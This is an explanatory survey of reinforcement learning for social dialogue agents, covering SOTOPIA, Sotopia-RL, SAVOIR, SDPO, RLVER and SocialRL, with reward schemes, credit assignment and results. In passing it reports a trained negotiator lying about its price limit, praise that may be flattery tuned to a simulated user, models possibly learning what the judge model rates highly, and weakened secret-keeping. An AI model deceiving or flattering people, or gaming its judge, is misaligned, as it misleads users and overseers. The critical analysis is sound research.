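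After supervised fine-tuning, the model got 10.5% of the reference actions right, and reinforcement learning raised this to 15.4%. Without the supervised stage, it reached only 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues tested only on new scenes from their own dataset and didn't compare their reward with one for the final actions alone. One of their two action measures also combines the same three kinds of overlap as the reward, with the same weights. Sensible plans also lose points under this method if they differ from the reference.

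### Checking every belief in a trace

For stories about moving objects, a program can work out the correct belief after every event. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for describing how events change what people believe. When a question asks what Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks, the language model restates this nested belief after each sentence of the story. The program marks each statement as right or wrong, which catches mistakes in the reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

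They used these marks to train a verifier on 20,000 examples from the Hi-ToM script. The verifier is a model that estimates whether each step is correct. An unmodified model then wrote up to 1,024 traces per question, and they used the verifier's scores to choose which answer to accept, rather than as a reward. Accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 47.4% to 81.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 75.1% to 84.5% for Qwen3-4B. Taking the most common answer didn't help, so the gain came from the verifier and not merely from sampling more traces.

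The verifier also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 84.4% to 89.4% on Michal Kosinski's false-belief tests, which people wrote by hand. The reported scores use the best of four ways of combining the step scores, which probably overstates the benefit. The smallest model got slightly worse on the false-belief questions themselves. The same marks could serve as a process reward in training, at least for stories simple enough to translate into logic. The program needs a record of who perceived each event and whom each person trusts, which most conversations don't include.

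## Simulated conversations as a training ground

People usually want a result from a conversation, such as a lower price or a friend's company on a trip. Researchers therefore let a model talk with a simulated partner and reward the model for how the conversation turns out.

### A conversation as a decision problem

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Samuel, a software developer, wants his friend Mia, a high school principal, to join him on a weekend trip. He has invited her, and she has declined because of other commitments. A language model playing Samuel must produce the third turn. Its prompt contains the scenario, Samuel's profile and goal, most of Mia's profile and the two turns so far. The prompt lists Mia's goal and secrets as "Unknown".

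Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, describe such conversations in the standard terms of reinforcement learning:

| Term | Meaning | For the model playing Samuel |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything that affects how the conversation continues | The scenario, both people's profiles, goals, beliefs and emotions, and all turns so far |
| Observation | The part of the state that the agent can see | The scenario, his own profile and goal, what he knows about Mia, and all turns so far |
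| Action | What the agent does in one turn | Speaking, making a gesture, doing something physical (such as showing Mia photos), doing nothing or leaving |
| Reward | A number for how well things went | A rating of how far Samuel achieved his goal |

The policy chooses an action based on the observation and the agent's own goal. The partner's reply then becomes part of the next observation.

A decision problem is partially observable if the agent can't see something that affects what happens next. In these conversations, the hidden information is mainly the partner's goal. Samuel should suggest another date if Mia really is busy, but offer to share expenses if she is worried about the cost. The conversation so far could be identical in both cases, so Samuel has to work out what Mia wants from how she responds.

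An ideal agent would give each possible goal a probability and update it after every reply. Suppose a buyer thinks a seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $450 or $600, and offers $500. A seller with the $600 limit always refuses, while one with the $450 limit refuses 20% of the time to hold out for more. After a refusal, the probability that the limit is $600 is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%.

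Language models don't normally carry out this calculation. To use GRPO, Yu and colleagues treat the conversation so far, together with the agent's own goal, as if it were the whole state. They call this an approximation, but it loses little in principle if the partners always come from the same population, because anything the agent could infer about a partner must come from the conversation. However, the agent can earn the reward without inferring anything. A habit that works on most partners, such as always offering to pay, may score as well as finding out what a particular partner wants.

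### SOTOPIA

Both studies use SOTOPIA, the environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues presented in *SOTOPIA* (2023). It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, using material from earlier datasets such as the bargaining game of Lewis and colleagues, and the researchers corrected them by hand and discarded 10%. Some scenarios are cooperative, some are competitive, and many mix the two. In one, two people on a cold camping trip have only one blanket.

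In every scenario, each character has a goal that the other can't see. A character's profile includes an age, an occupation, personality traits, moral values, a decision-making style and a secret. Relatives, friends and romantic partners see all of each other's profiles except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. The characters take turns until one leaves or they reach 20 turns.

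At the end, a judge scores each character on seven dimensions. Wang, Yu and colleagues gave their human raters a worked example about two good friends, Donovan and Noah, who are choosing a film. Donovan's private goal is to get Noah to watch a comedy, but Noah has other preferences. Donovan suggests a comedy, adapts his arguments to Noah's replies and offers to buy him a boba tea. They agree on a compromise that gives Donovan his comedy. His scores are:

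| Dimension | Range | Donovan's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 9 | He persuaded Noah |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 | He behaved naturally and responded to Noah |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 2 | He learned almost nothing new |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 3 | They settled a disagreement respectfully |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | −1 | He has to pay for the tea |
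| Secret | −10 to 0 | 0 | He didn't reveal that he had leaked classified information |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 | He broke no norms or laws |

The overall score is the average of the seven scores, here 22/7, or about 3.1. Because their ranges differ, the highest possible average is 40/7, or about 5.7, so an overall score between 3 and 4 is better than it looks.

Training studies mostly rely on the goal score. When language models played the characters, GPT-4's goal ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71, the highest of the seven dimensions. The correlation for secrets was only 0.22. Agreement with humans on goals can weaken once a model has trained on the judge's ratings.

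Zhou and colleagues also identified the 20 tasks hardest for GPT-4, each a scenario with a particular pair of characters. On these, GPT-4 averaged a goal score of 4.85 when talking with people, while people talking with each other averaged 6.15. Bargaining was one of its weaknesses. In a scenario about a phone listed at $650, the buyer's target is $454 and the seller's is $610. As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so any concession took it past its target. A human buyer opened at $400. Later studies use the full set of 90 scenarios with two pairs of characters each, along with 14 hard scenarios with ten pairs each, or 140 conversations.

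An agent's goal score also depends on its partner and on the judge. In a scenario where two people try to find a mutual friend, GPT-4 failed because its partner, Llama-2, kept ignoring its questions. Yu and colleagues tested one 7B model on the hard scenarios with different partners and judges. It scored 5.91 with GPT-4o as the partner and 6.88 with Qwen2.5-72B. With the partner fixed, its score ranged from 6.06 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge to 7.19 with Qwen2.5-72B. Goal scores from papers that use different partners or judges are therefore not directly comparable.

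### Judge, partner or rule

SOTOPIA uses an outside judge, but the conversation partner or a fixed rule can also provide the score. Suppose the phone sells for $500, which is $46 more than the buyer's target. A judge reads the conversation and the buyer's goal, then scores the buyer out of 10. Two judges may reasonably choose different scores.

If the seller gave the rating instead, the buyer could raise it by paying more. Partner ratings therefore suit conversations meant to help or please the partner, not those in which the two sides want opposite things.

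*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a rule that scores negotiations only by the sale price. The model plays a seller who negotiates privately with several buyers and has a limited number of turns to divide among them. The reward is the seller's profit as a share of the profit at the list price, with a maximum of 1. If a phone listed at $650 cost the seller $450, selling it for $500 would earn $50 of a possible $200, for a reward of 0.25. Failing to sell earns 0, and agreeing to a price below cost brings a penalty.

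This kind of reward is verifiable, but it ignores everything except the price. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a conversation in which a trained buyer has a budget of $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The buyer offers $25, the seller asks for $35, and the buyer gets the item for $30 after claiming that it can go no higher. It captures $26 of the $32.76 between the seller's cost and its own budget, or 79%. Unlike GPT-4 with the phone, it leaves itself room to make concessions. But its claim about its limit is false, and this reward doesn't penalize that.

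### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed example of partner grading. The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained Qwen2.5-7B to comfort people who are upset. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user based on a description that includes a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.

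After each message from the model, the simulator writes down how the message would make the user feel and adjusts an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then writes a reply that fits the new mood. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios on subjects such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. In some runs, the model had to write out its thoughts before each message and got no reward if it didn't.

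The researchers call these rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each change of mood step by step from the user's personality, goals and conversation. But the score is still a language model's judgement, not the result of a fixed rule, and it could be consistent without being accurate. The scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which is better evidence of accuracy than consistency alone.

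The table shows average final emotion scores. A conversation counts as a success if it brings the user to the top of the scale and as a failure if it ends below 10. The last column covers everyday small talk, which the training did not include.

| Model | Emotional support | Successes | Failures | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
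| PPO with written thoughts | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with written thoughts | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

The best trained model almost matched GPT-4o at emotional support but was 19 points behind it at small talk. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning what works on this simulator. The training did little damage to other skills. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 77.8% to 76.6%.

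Wang, Ma and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each message. After PPO training with written thoughts, the model used praise more often and responded to the user's underlying feelings more than eight times as often as before training. It rarely gave advice, but its advice now raised the user's mood instead of lowering it. Models trained without written thoughts tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". The increase in praise could reflect better understanding or flattery that works.

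Training with a more demanding simulated user produced worse models. The researchers built a simulator whose users revealed less about their feelings and accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. Models trained with it scored 66.4 instead of 79.2 on the standard test with written thoughts, and 19.8 instead of 61.7 without them. They also did worse when the demanding simulator played the users in the test, scoring 44.7 instead of 59.6 with written thoughts. The researchers suggest that a weak model rarely gets useful feedback from such a user. GRPO has a similar problem with questions that are too hard.

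### Imitation followed by practice

*SOTOPIA-π* was the first method for improving a model with SOTOPIA's goal scores. Wang, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write new training scenarios, so that none appeared in the test, and then trained Mistral-7B, an open model, in two steps.

In the first step, imitation, two copies of GPT-4 acted out 100 scenarios, with ten pairs of characters for each. GPT-4 also judged the conversations, and Mistral-7B learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the turns of the characters who did best. In the second step, two copies of the trained model talked with each other. GPT-4 rated these conversations, and the model trained on the top 20% from each scenario.

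The second step, which the researchers call self-reinforcement, is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the reward only determines which conversations the model copies. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't make the turns in bad conversations less likely. Ranking conversations within each scenario was important because a fixed minimum score had worked poorly when scenarios varied in difficulty.

The table shows goal scores with GPT-3.5 as the partner. The last two columns compare GPT-4's ratings with human ratings on the same number of hard conversations.

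| Model | All scenarios | Hard, 140 conversations | Hard, 28 conversations | Hard, 28 conversations, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 5.07 | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 5.83 | 4.12 | 3.96 | 3.32 |
| Imitation only | 7.27 | 5.25 | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| Both steps | 7.62 | 5.34 | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.92 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

A 7B model could match GPT-4 across all the scenarios, a striking result in 2024. Most of the gain came from imitation, which added 2.2 points, while self-reinforcement added another 0.35. On the hard scenarios, self-reinforcement added 0.89 points in the set of 28 conversations but only 0.09 in the set of 140. Human raters also gave a higher average after self-reinforcement, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They still rated the trained model almost a full point below GPT-4, a much wider gap than in GPT-4's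 own ratings.

In the human ratings, the partner's goal score rose from 2.98 with the untrained model to 5.55 with the trained one. Wang, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sides reached agreement more often. But the partner scored higher than the trained model itself, which got 4.29. With GPT-4 as the agent, the order was reversed, with GPT-4 scoring 5.25 and its partner 3.64. The 7B model had apparently become better at reaching agreements than at achieving its own goals through them.

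Yu and colleagues later applied the same method to Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the model to imitate. Self-reinforcement raised the goal score on the hard scenarios only slightly, from 6.76 to 6.84, and lowered it on the full set from 7.80 to 7.36. Poor credit assignment may be the reason, since this step reinforces every turn the agent took in a highly rated conversation.

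## Dividing credit for a conversation among its utterances

Donovan got a goal score of 9 for persuading Noah to watch a comedy. The score doesn't show whether his arguments or the offer of boba tea persuaded Noah. Training that reinforces everything Donovan said also reinforces his small talk and any clumsy remark that Noah overlooked. After a failed conversation, the same training discourages the good moves along with the mistake that caused the failure.

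Such errors average out over enough conversations, because useful remarks appear more often in successful ones. But simulated conversations are slow to generate. GRPO's group comparisons also suit them poorly, because two conversations no longer share a prompt once their first utterances differ. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support, points out that if the model tried several utterances at every turn and continued each one to the end, the number of conversations would grow exponentially. Four alternatives at each of ten turns would produce more than a million conversations.

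### Credit from a model that has seen the ending

Yu and colleagues' method, Sotopia-RL, uses a language model to divide the credit. GPT-4o plays both sides of conversations in 100 scenarios and judges the results. It then uses the full conversation, including the ending, to rate how much each of an agent's utterances mattered to that agent's goal, from 0 for no impact to 3 for significant impact. The researchers instruct GPT-4o to rate importance rather than quality and to consider how the partner reacted. Anything the agent says after reaching its goal can get at most 1.

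On a scale from 0 to 1, this rating is the utterance's attribution, αₜ. The reward for utterance t is

rₜ = G × αₜ

where G is the goal score for the whole conversation. Yu and colleagues call this direct attribution. Suppose Donovan made three utterances, with attributions of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The table compares direct attribution with two alternatives.

| Scheme | Suggests a comedy | Answers Noah's objections | Offers to buy tea |
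|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Scaled | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Direct | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Uniform credit gives every utterance the full score, though the paper's appendix instead divides the score equally, which would give each utterance 3. Scaled credit divides the 9 points in proportion to the attributions, so an utterance earns less when more of the others are useful. If Donovan had made three more utterances with attributions of 2/3, the offer of tea would earn 2.25 under the scaled scheme but still 9 under the direct one. Yu and colleagues also tried giving the whole score to the single most important utterance.

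GPT-4o repeats the procedure for two other SOTOPIA dimensions, relationship and knowledge. The three rewards have different ranges, so Yu and colleagues first normalize each one:

normalized reward = (reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

The final reward is the average of the three. If the offer of tea gets 1 for the goal, 0.8 for the relationship and 0 for knowledge, its reward is 0.6.

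The paper doesn't specify whether the lowest and highest rewards come from the same conversation or from the whole dataset. If they come from the same conversation, Donovan's direct rewards of 3, 6 and 9 scale to 0, 0.5 and 1. With a goal score of 3 instead of 9, his direct rewards would have been 1, 2 and 3, which also scale to 0, 0.5 and 1. The goal score would cancel out, so the best line in a failed conversation would earn as much as the best line in a successful one.

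These labels exist only for finished conversations, but training needs a score for each new utterance as soon as the policy produces it. Yu and colleagues therefore train a reward model, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the label from the utterance and the dialogue before it. The policy first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. Then, at each of many points in a conversation, it generates 16 utterances, which the reward model scores for GRPO. Scoring an utterance doesn't require continuing the conversation, so the training loop is the same as for a single question such as the Sally-Anne test.

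GPT-4o's labels roughly match human opinion. Four people rated the utterances in 20 conversations, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93. This shows agreement about which utterances look important, but neither the people nor GPT-4o could observe how a conversation would have gone without those utterances.

### What the reward has to contain

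The table shows goal scores on the hard scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as the partner and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Goal reward, uniform | 5.61 |
| Goal reward, one utterance only | 6.64 |
| Goal reward, scaled | 6.74 |
| Goal reward, direct | 7.21 |
| Relationship reward, direct | 7.24 |
| Knowledge reward, direct | 6.93 |
| All three, direct | 7.81 |
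| All three, labels assigned without seeing the ending | 6.69 |

With uniform credit, the model scored more than a point lower after reinforcement learning than before, possibly because of how GRPO uses the reward model. The reward model here learns to predict the score of the whole conversation, which depends heavily on the scenario and on what both sides have already said. These are the same for all 16 candidate utterances, so their predicted scores will differ only slightly, perhaps for no good reason. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

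Training worked much better when the labeler could see how the conversation ended. When GPT-4o labeled each utterance from the preceding dialogue alone, the trained model scored 6.69, no better than after imitation. A question about someone's budget, for example, may seem unimportant until it leads to a deal five turns later.

The results for the other dimensions are harder to explain. A model rewarded only for improving the relationship did as well on goals as one rewarded for goals. Yu and colleagues suggest that the dimensions capture related but distinct parts of a good conversation, so combining them makes the reward model more robust. But adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered the goal score to 6.30. Doubling the weight of one of the three original dimensions also lowered it, to between 7.05 and 7.41, and doubling the weight of the goal lowered it most. Yu and colleagues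 say the choice of weights has little impact, but these differences are as large as some they attribute to better credit assignment.

The combined reward also made the model worse at keeping secrets. Over all 90 scenarios, its score for keeping secrets, which runs from −10 to 0, fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61. The reward did not discourage the model from giving secrets away, and sharing one can help build a relationship.

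With GPT-4o as the partner, the model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o and 6.64 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yu and colleagues argue that the model must have learned more than an imitation of GPT-4o, since a pure imitator could at best equal the original. This is a fair argument that the model does more than copy GPT-4o's utterances. However, GPT-4o also supplied the labels and judged the test, so the model could have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly, which is not necessarily what GPT-4o would say.

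### Shapley values

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that Yu and colleagues' labels depend on how one conversation happened to end. A shrewd proposal gets little credit if the partner rejects it on a whim. Feng, Jiang and colleagues prefer expected utility, the average outcome over the ways the conversation could continue, weighted by how likely each is.

To estimate it, they keep some of the agent's utterances, together with the partner's replies to them, and delete the rest. Two language models then continue the shortened conversation to its end. They do this twice for each set of utterances S, and the average score is the value v(S). The score combines goal, relationship and knowledge with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

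The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the total among the utterances. For n utterances forming the set N, the credit of utterance i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out utterance i, and |S| is the number of utterances in S. The second bracket is what utterance i adds to that set. The first makes φᵢ the average of these additions over all the orders in which one could put the conversation together.

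One of the paper's examples involves Mia, who wants to finish a level of a video game, and Benjamin, who wants help with a speech. Suppose Mia says only two things. She promises to help with the speech afterward, and she commits to finishing the game within five minutes. Suppose also that the simulations give these values:

| Utterances kept | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Promise only | 6 |
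| Time limit only | 7 |
| Both | 9 |

If the promise comes first, it adds 6 − 5 = 1. If it comes second, it adds 9 − 7 = 2. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. The time limit adds 7 − 5 = 2 if it comes first and 9 − 6 = 3 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5. The two values sum to 4, the difference between keeping both utterances (9) and keeping neither (5). On their own the utterances add 1 and 2, so together they produce 1 extra point, which the method splits equally.

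The Shapley value is the only division that meets a short list of conditions, including that the credits sum to the total and that an utterance that never changes the value gets nothing. These conditions don't ensure that the value itself is right. Two simulated endings give a rough estimate of an average, and cutting utterances out of a conversation can leave the partner replying to something that is no longer there. The Shapley value also compares an utterance with its absence, whereas a policy has to choose between that utterance and the other things it could say at the same point.

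Feng and colleagues then rescale the Shapley values to run from 0 to 10, which breaks one of the guarantees. In the full version of the example, Mia makes four utterances with Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The last utterance gets the lowest possible reward even though it helped a little, and the rewards no longer sum to anything meaningful. As with Yu and colleagues' normalization, the best utterance would get a 10 even in a conversation that went badly.

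The number of sets doubles with each added utterance, so Feng and colleagues estimate the Shapley values from a sample of the sets. For eight utterances, they value 98 of the 256 sets, using 196 simulated continuations. They favor sets with very few or nearly all of the utterances because these reveal the most about individual contributions. The rest of the method resembles Sotopia-RL. They train a reward model to predict the credits and use GRPO to train the policy.

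On the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the results were:

| Method | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL, as rerun by Feng and colleagues | 6.68 |
| Expected utility without Shapley values | 6.89 |
| Shapley values without expected utility | 6.96 |
| Both | 7.18 |

Feng and colleagues report that SAVOIR improves on Sotopia-RL by 7.5%, but this figure depends on their rerun of Sotopia-RL. Yu and colleagues' published score for Sotopia-RL was 7.17, only 0.01 lower than SAVOIR's. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and Sotopia-RL scored 6.54. Changing the weights of the three dimensions moved SAVOIR's score by up to 0.2, about as much as adding expected utility did.

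The third row of the table is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, this version uses the final outcome of the conversation as the value of every set of utterances. But then adding an utterance to a set would never change its value, and all the Shapley values would be zero. The actual procedure must have differed from this description.

SAVOIR's advantage is clearer in human ratings. Five people compared the credits from the two reward models and found SAVOIR's fairer in 67.1% of cases and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 15.7%. They also rated the SAVOIR model's responses more strategic, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.41. These ratings covered only 14 scenarios, and the raters agreed only moderately.

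### Comparing two versions of the same stretch

Instead of giving each utterance a number, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, train on pairs of better and worse dialogue. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely and a rejected text less likely without a reward model. They begin with Llama-3.1-8B, which they first train to imitate GPT-4-turbo, and build each pair in four steps:

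1. They take a conversation with a goal score below 7, and GPT-4o picks an utterance that mattered to the goal and could have been better.
2. The model replays the conversation from that point five times.
3. They keep the best replay, provided it beats the original on the goal or the relationship.
4. GPT-4o marks the segment of the replay that made the difference, and they pair it with a segment of the same length from the original.

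In 89% of the 1,019 pairs, the segment is three turns long, consisting of an utterance, the partner's reply and the next utterance. Cutting off the rest keeps farewells and pleasantries out of the training. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(β Σₜ [log (π(yₜ⁺) / π₀(yₜ⁺)) − log (π(yₜ⁻) / π₀(yₜ⁻))])

Here yₜ⁺ and yₜ⁻ are the model's utterances in the better and worse segments, π is the probability that the model now gives them in their context, and π₀ is the probability before this training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If the better segment becomes ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49. The segments need equal lengths because the derivation contains a constant for each turn, and these constants cancel only if both segments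 have the same number of turns. When Ma and colleagues paired segments of three turns with single turns, the trained model could no longer hold a conversation.

Replaying a conversation from a chosen point also provides several attempts that start from the same situation, which GRPO lacks in conversation. If one attempt turns out better than another, the difference must come from something that happened after that point, though it may be a more agreeable reply from the partner rather than a better utterance from the model.

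The table shows goal scores with GPT-4o as the partner. All the methods below imitation start from the imitation-trained model.

| Training | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.70 | 6.17 |
| Imitation | 7.53 | 5.71 |
| Pairs of single utterances | 7.80 | 6.37 |
| Pairs of whole conversations | 8.02 | 6.47 |
| Pairs of segments | 8.13 | 6.69 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 7.90 | 6.10 |

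Imitation made the model worse against GPT-4o, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the model becoming too easy to persuade. Segments then did better than either single utterances or whole conversations. But the whole-conversation method used different replays, which started from the first turn, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of narrowing the credit. A closer comparison uses the replays from the faulty utterance and counts everything that follows it. This scored 7.97 on all scenarios, compared with 8.13 for segments whose endpoints GPT-4o chose. Always taking three turns scored 8.10, so GPT-4o's choice of endpoint added almost nothing when GPT-4o was also the conversation partner. When the model talked with a copy of itself, the chosen segments had a larger lead, with 8.56 compared with 8.40 for three turns and 8.19 for everything after the fault.

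Three of the paper's authors checked the utterance GPT-4o had chosen as faulty in each of 40 pairs. On average, they judged 27 choices correct, 11 debatable and 2 wrong. They found most of the debatable choices reasonable but couldn't tell whether they were the best ones.

### Better credit or denser reward

Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR give the policy a reward for every utterance instead of one at the end of the conversation. Their gains seem to come from information about which utterances mattered, given how the conversation turned out, and not just from more frequent feedback. Yu and colleagues' ablations are good evidence for this. Rewarding every utterance did not improve on imitation when credit was uniform or when labels were assigned without seeing how the conversation ended.

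However, uniform credit is a poor stand-in for ordinary training on whole conversations. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such training with a method that also rewards each utterance. In the baseline, GRPO compares complete conversations that start from the same scenario and gives every utterance in a conversation the same advantage. The method adds a reward for each utterance without needing a judge to label them. It trains a second model on pairs of conversations, one with a goal score above 6 and one without, to make the successful one more likely. An utterance gets a positive reward if this second model finds it more probable than the policy did. The scores are for the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, averaged over three runs.

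| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.51 | 5.82 |
| GRPO, one score per conversation | 6.42 | 6.68 |
| GRPO with added utterance rewards | 6.76 | 7.16 |

The single score alone produced about two thirds to three quarters of the total gain. Comparing real outcomes evidently works much better than passing the same score through a reward model that predicts the outcome from half a conversation. The utterance rewards added 0.34 and 0.48 points. The paper reports the second gain as 48%, but it is 7%. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a related method for tutoring and recommendation that also derives its turn rewards from outcomes and performs competitively with separately trained models while using a fraction of the resources.

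Liu and colleagues tested reward density more directly on a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Adding the game's own penalties for each step raised the success rate only from 85.9% to 87.5%, while the learned step rewards raised it to 93.0%. This was a single run on a task with no partner, but it agrees with Yu and colleagues' result that frequent rewards are not enough.

The evidence that one careful way of dividing credit beats another is much weaker. In training, direct attribution with all three dimensions did better than scaled credit for the goal alone. The order reversed when Yu and colleagues used their reward models without reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several utterances proposed by the imitation-trained model. Scaled credit for the goal alone scored 7.20, while direct attribution with all three dimensions scored 6.85, barely above the 6.76 of the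 model without selection. If direct attribution with all three dimensions gave the most accurate credit, it should also have been best at picking utterances.

Many of the differences could also be due to chance. In Liu and colleagues' three GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of the goal score was 0.31, larger than the gain from either half of SAVOIR. The amount of data mattered more than the choice of method. Feng and colleagues raised SAVOIR's score from 6.23 to 7.18 by labeling 7,500 conversations instead of 2,000, a gain almost twice the gap between SAVOIR and their rerun of Sotopia-RL.

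## Training on whole conversations and by self-play

Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR train the model on single utterances without continuing the conversation after each one, so the training doesn't capture how an early remark affects what can be said later. For example, a buyer who reveals a budget in the first turn can't credibly claim to have less money in the fifth.

*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with rewarding only immediate effects. Training can favor a reply that pleases the user now but leaves nothing more to talk about. It can also discourage a question that earns little reward now but would have revealed what the user cares about. The alternative is to let the model hold the whole conversation and pass later rewards back to earlier utterances.

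### Six rewards for every utterance

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, trained four small models this way. Each model talked with another language model, typically for 10 to 20 turns. After every utterance, a scoring model, Qwen3.5-35B, wrote two to four yes-or-no criteria for that moment in the conversation on each of six dimensions. The utterance's score on each dimension was the share of that dimension's criteria it passed.

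The last column of the table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B achieved its goal with GPT-5.5 as its partner when training left out that row's dimension. When trained on all six dimensions, it did so 63.3% of the time.

| Dimension | What it rewards | Goal achievement without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Progress toward the speaker's own goal | 55.3% |
| Strategic positioning | A suitable tactic, such as holding firm or making a concrete offer | 56.1% |
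| Relational attunement | Tact and attention to the partner's feelings | 61.8% |
| Persona consistency | Staying in character | 62.0% |
| Contextual coherence | Following from what both have said | 62.6% |
| Turn quality | A concise, natural and well-timed reply | 63.1% |

The scoring model also weights the dimensions, and the weights shift as the conversation goes on. Early turns emphasize coherence, character and rapport, and middle turns emphasize the goal and tactics. Late turns balance closing the matter with preserving the relationship. With sᵢ for the six scores and wᵢ for their weights, which sum to 1, the reward for an utterance is

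r = 0.3 × Σ wᵢsᵢ

and the last utterance also earns the outcome reward, with a weight of 1.

These weights make the outcome look more important than it is. An utterance with an average score of 0.8 earns 0.24, so ten earn 2.4, while success adds 1. The scheme can also reward delay. A conversation may end early once the model reaches its goal, but one more utterance adds up to 0.3, and postponing success by a turn reduces the outcome reward by only 5%. The criteria for turn quality penalize stalling, which should reduce this incentive.

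Wang, Wang and colleagues used PPO, with a value network that predicts the reward still to come from the current state of the dialogue, V(s). Each utterance produces a surprise,

δₜ = rₜ + 0.95 V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where sₜ is the dialogue before the utterance and sₜ₊₁ is the dialogue after the partner's reply. Suppose the prediction is 0.6 and an utterance earns 0.2. If the partner warms to it and the prediction rises to 0.8, the surprise is 0.2 + 0.76 − 0.6 = 0.36. If the partner takes offense and the prediction falls to 0.2, the surprise is −0.21, although the immediate reward was the same. The utterance's advantage also includes the surprises of later turns, each counting about 10% less than the one before. Every word in the utterance gets this advantage.

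### Why a group average is a poor baseline

GRPO has no value network. In the multi-turn version that Wang, Wang and colleagues analyze, the baseline for an utterance depends only on the group's average reward and the number of turns left. But two dialogues that began with the same scenario can be in very different states by the sixth turn.

Suppose that in one dialogue the partner has almost agreed, and a typical reply leads to a further reward of 1.2. In the other, the partner is offended, and a typical reply leads to 0.4. The group baseline is 0.8 for both. If a clumsy reply in the first dialogue leads to 1.0, it scores 0.2 above the baseline, although it is 0.2 worse than a typical reply there. If a good apology in the second leads to 0.6, it scores 0.2 below the baseline, although it is 0.2 better than a typical reply there. GRPO would therefore reinforce the clumsy reply and discourage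 the apology, while an accurate value network would do the opposite.

Over enough dialogues these errors cancel out. Subtracting the same number from the reward of every possible reply doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of the replies must still sum to 1. The cost is noise. Under some simplifying assumptions, the extra variance is

Δ = Σₘ E[‖Uₘ‖² (V(sₘ) − bₘ)²]

where m is the turn, sₘ is the dialogue before that turn, bₘ is the group baseline, and Uₘ is the direction in which the parameters would move to make the utterance more likely. In the example, the squared difference between value and baseline is 0.16 in both states.

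The argument assumes that the value network is accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues show that GRPO can be less noisy if the network's errors are larger than the mismatch. A group average can also work if every member of the group starts from the same state. Peng and colleagues sample several replies to the same dialogue history, simulate a few turns after each, and compare the results. They simulate fewer turns as the conversation goes on to limit computation.

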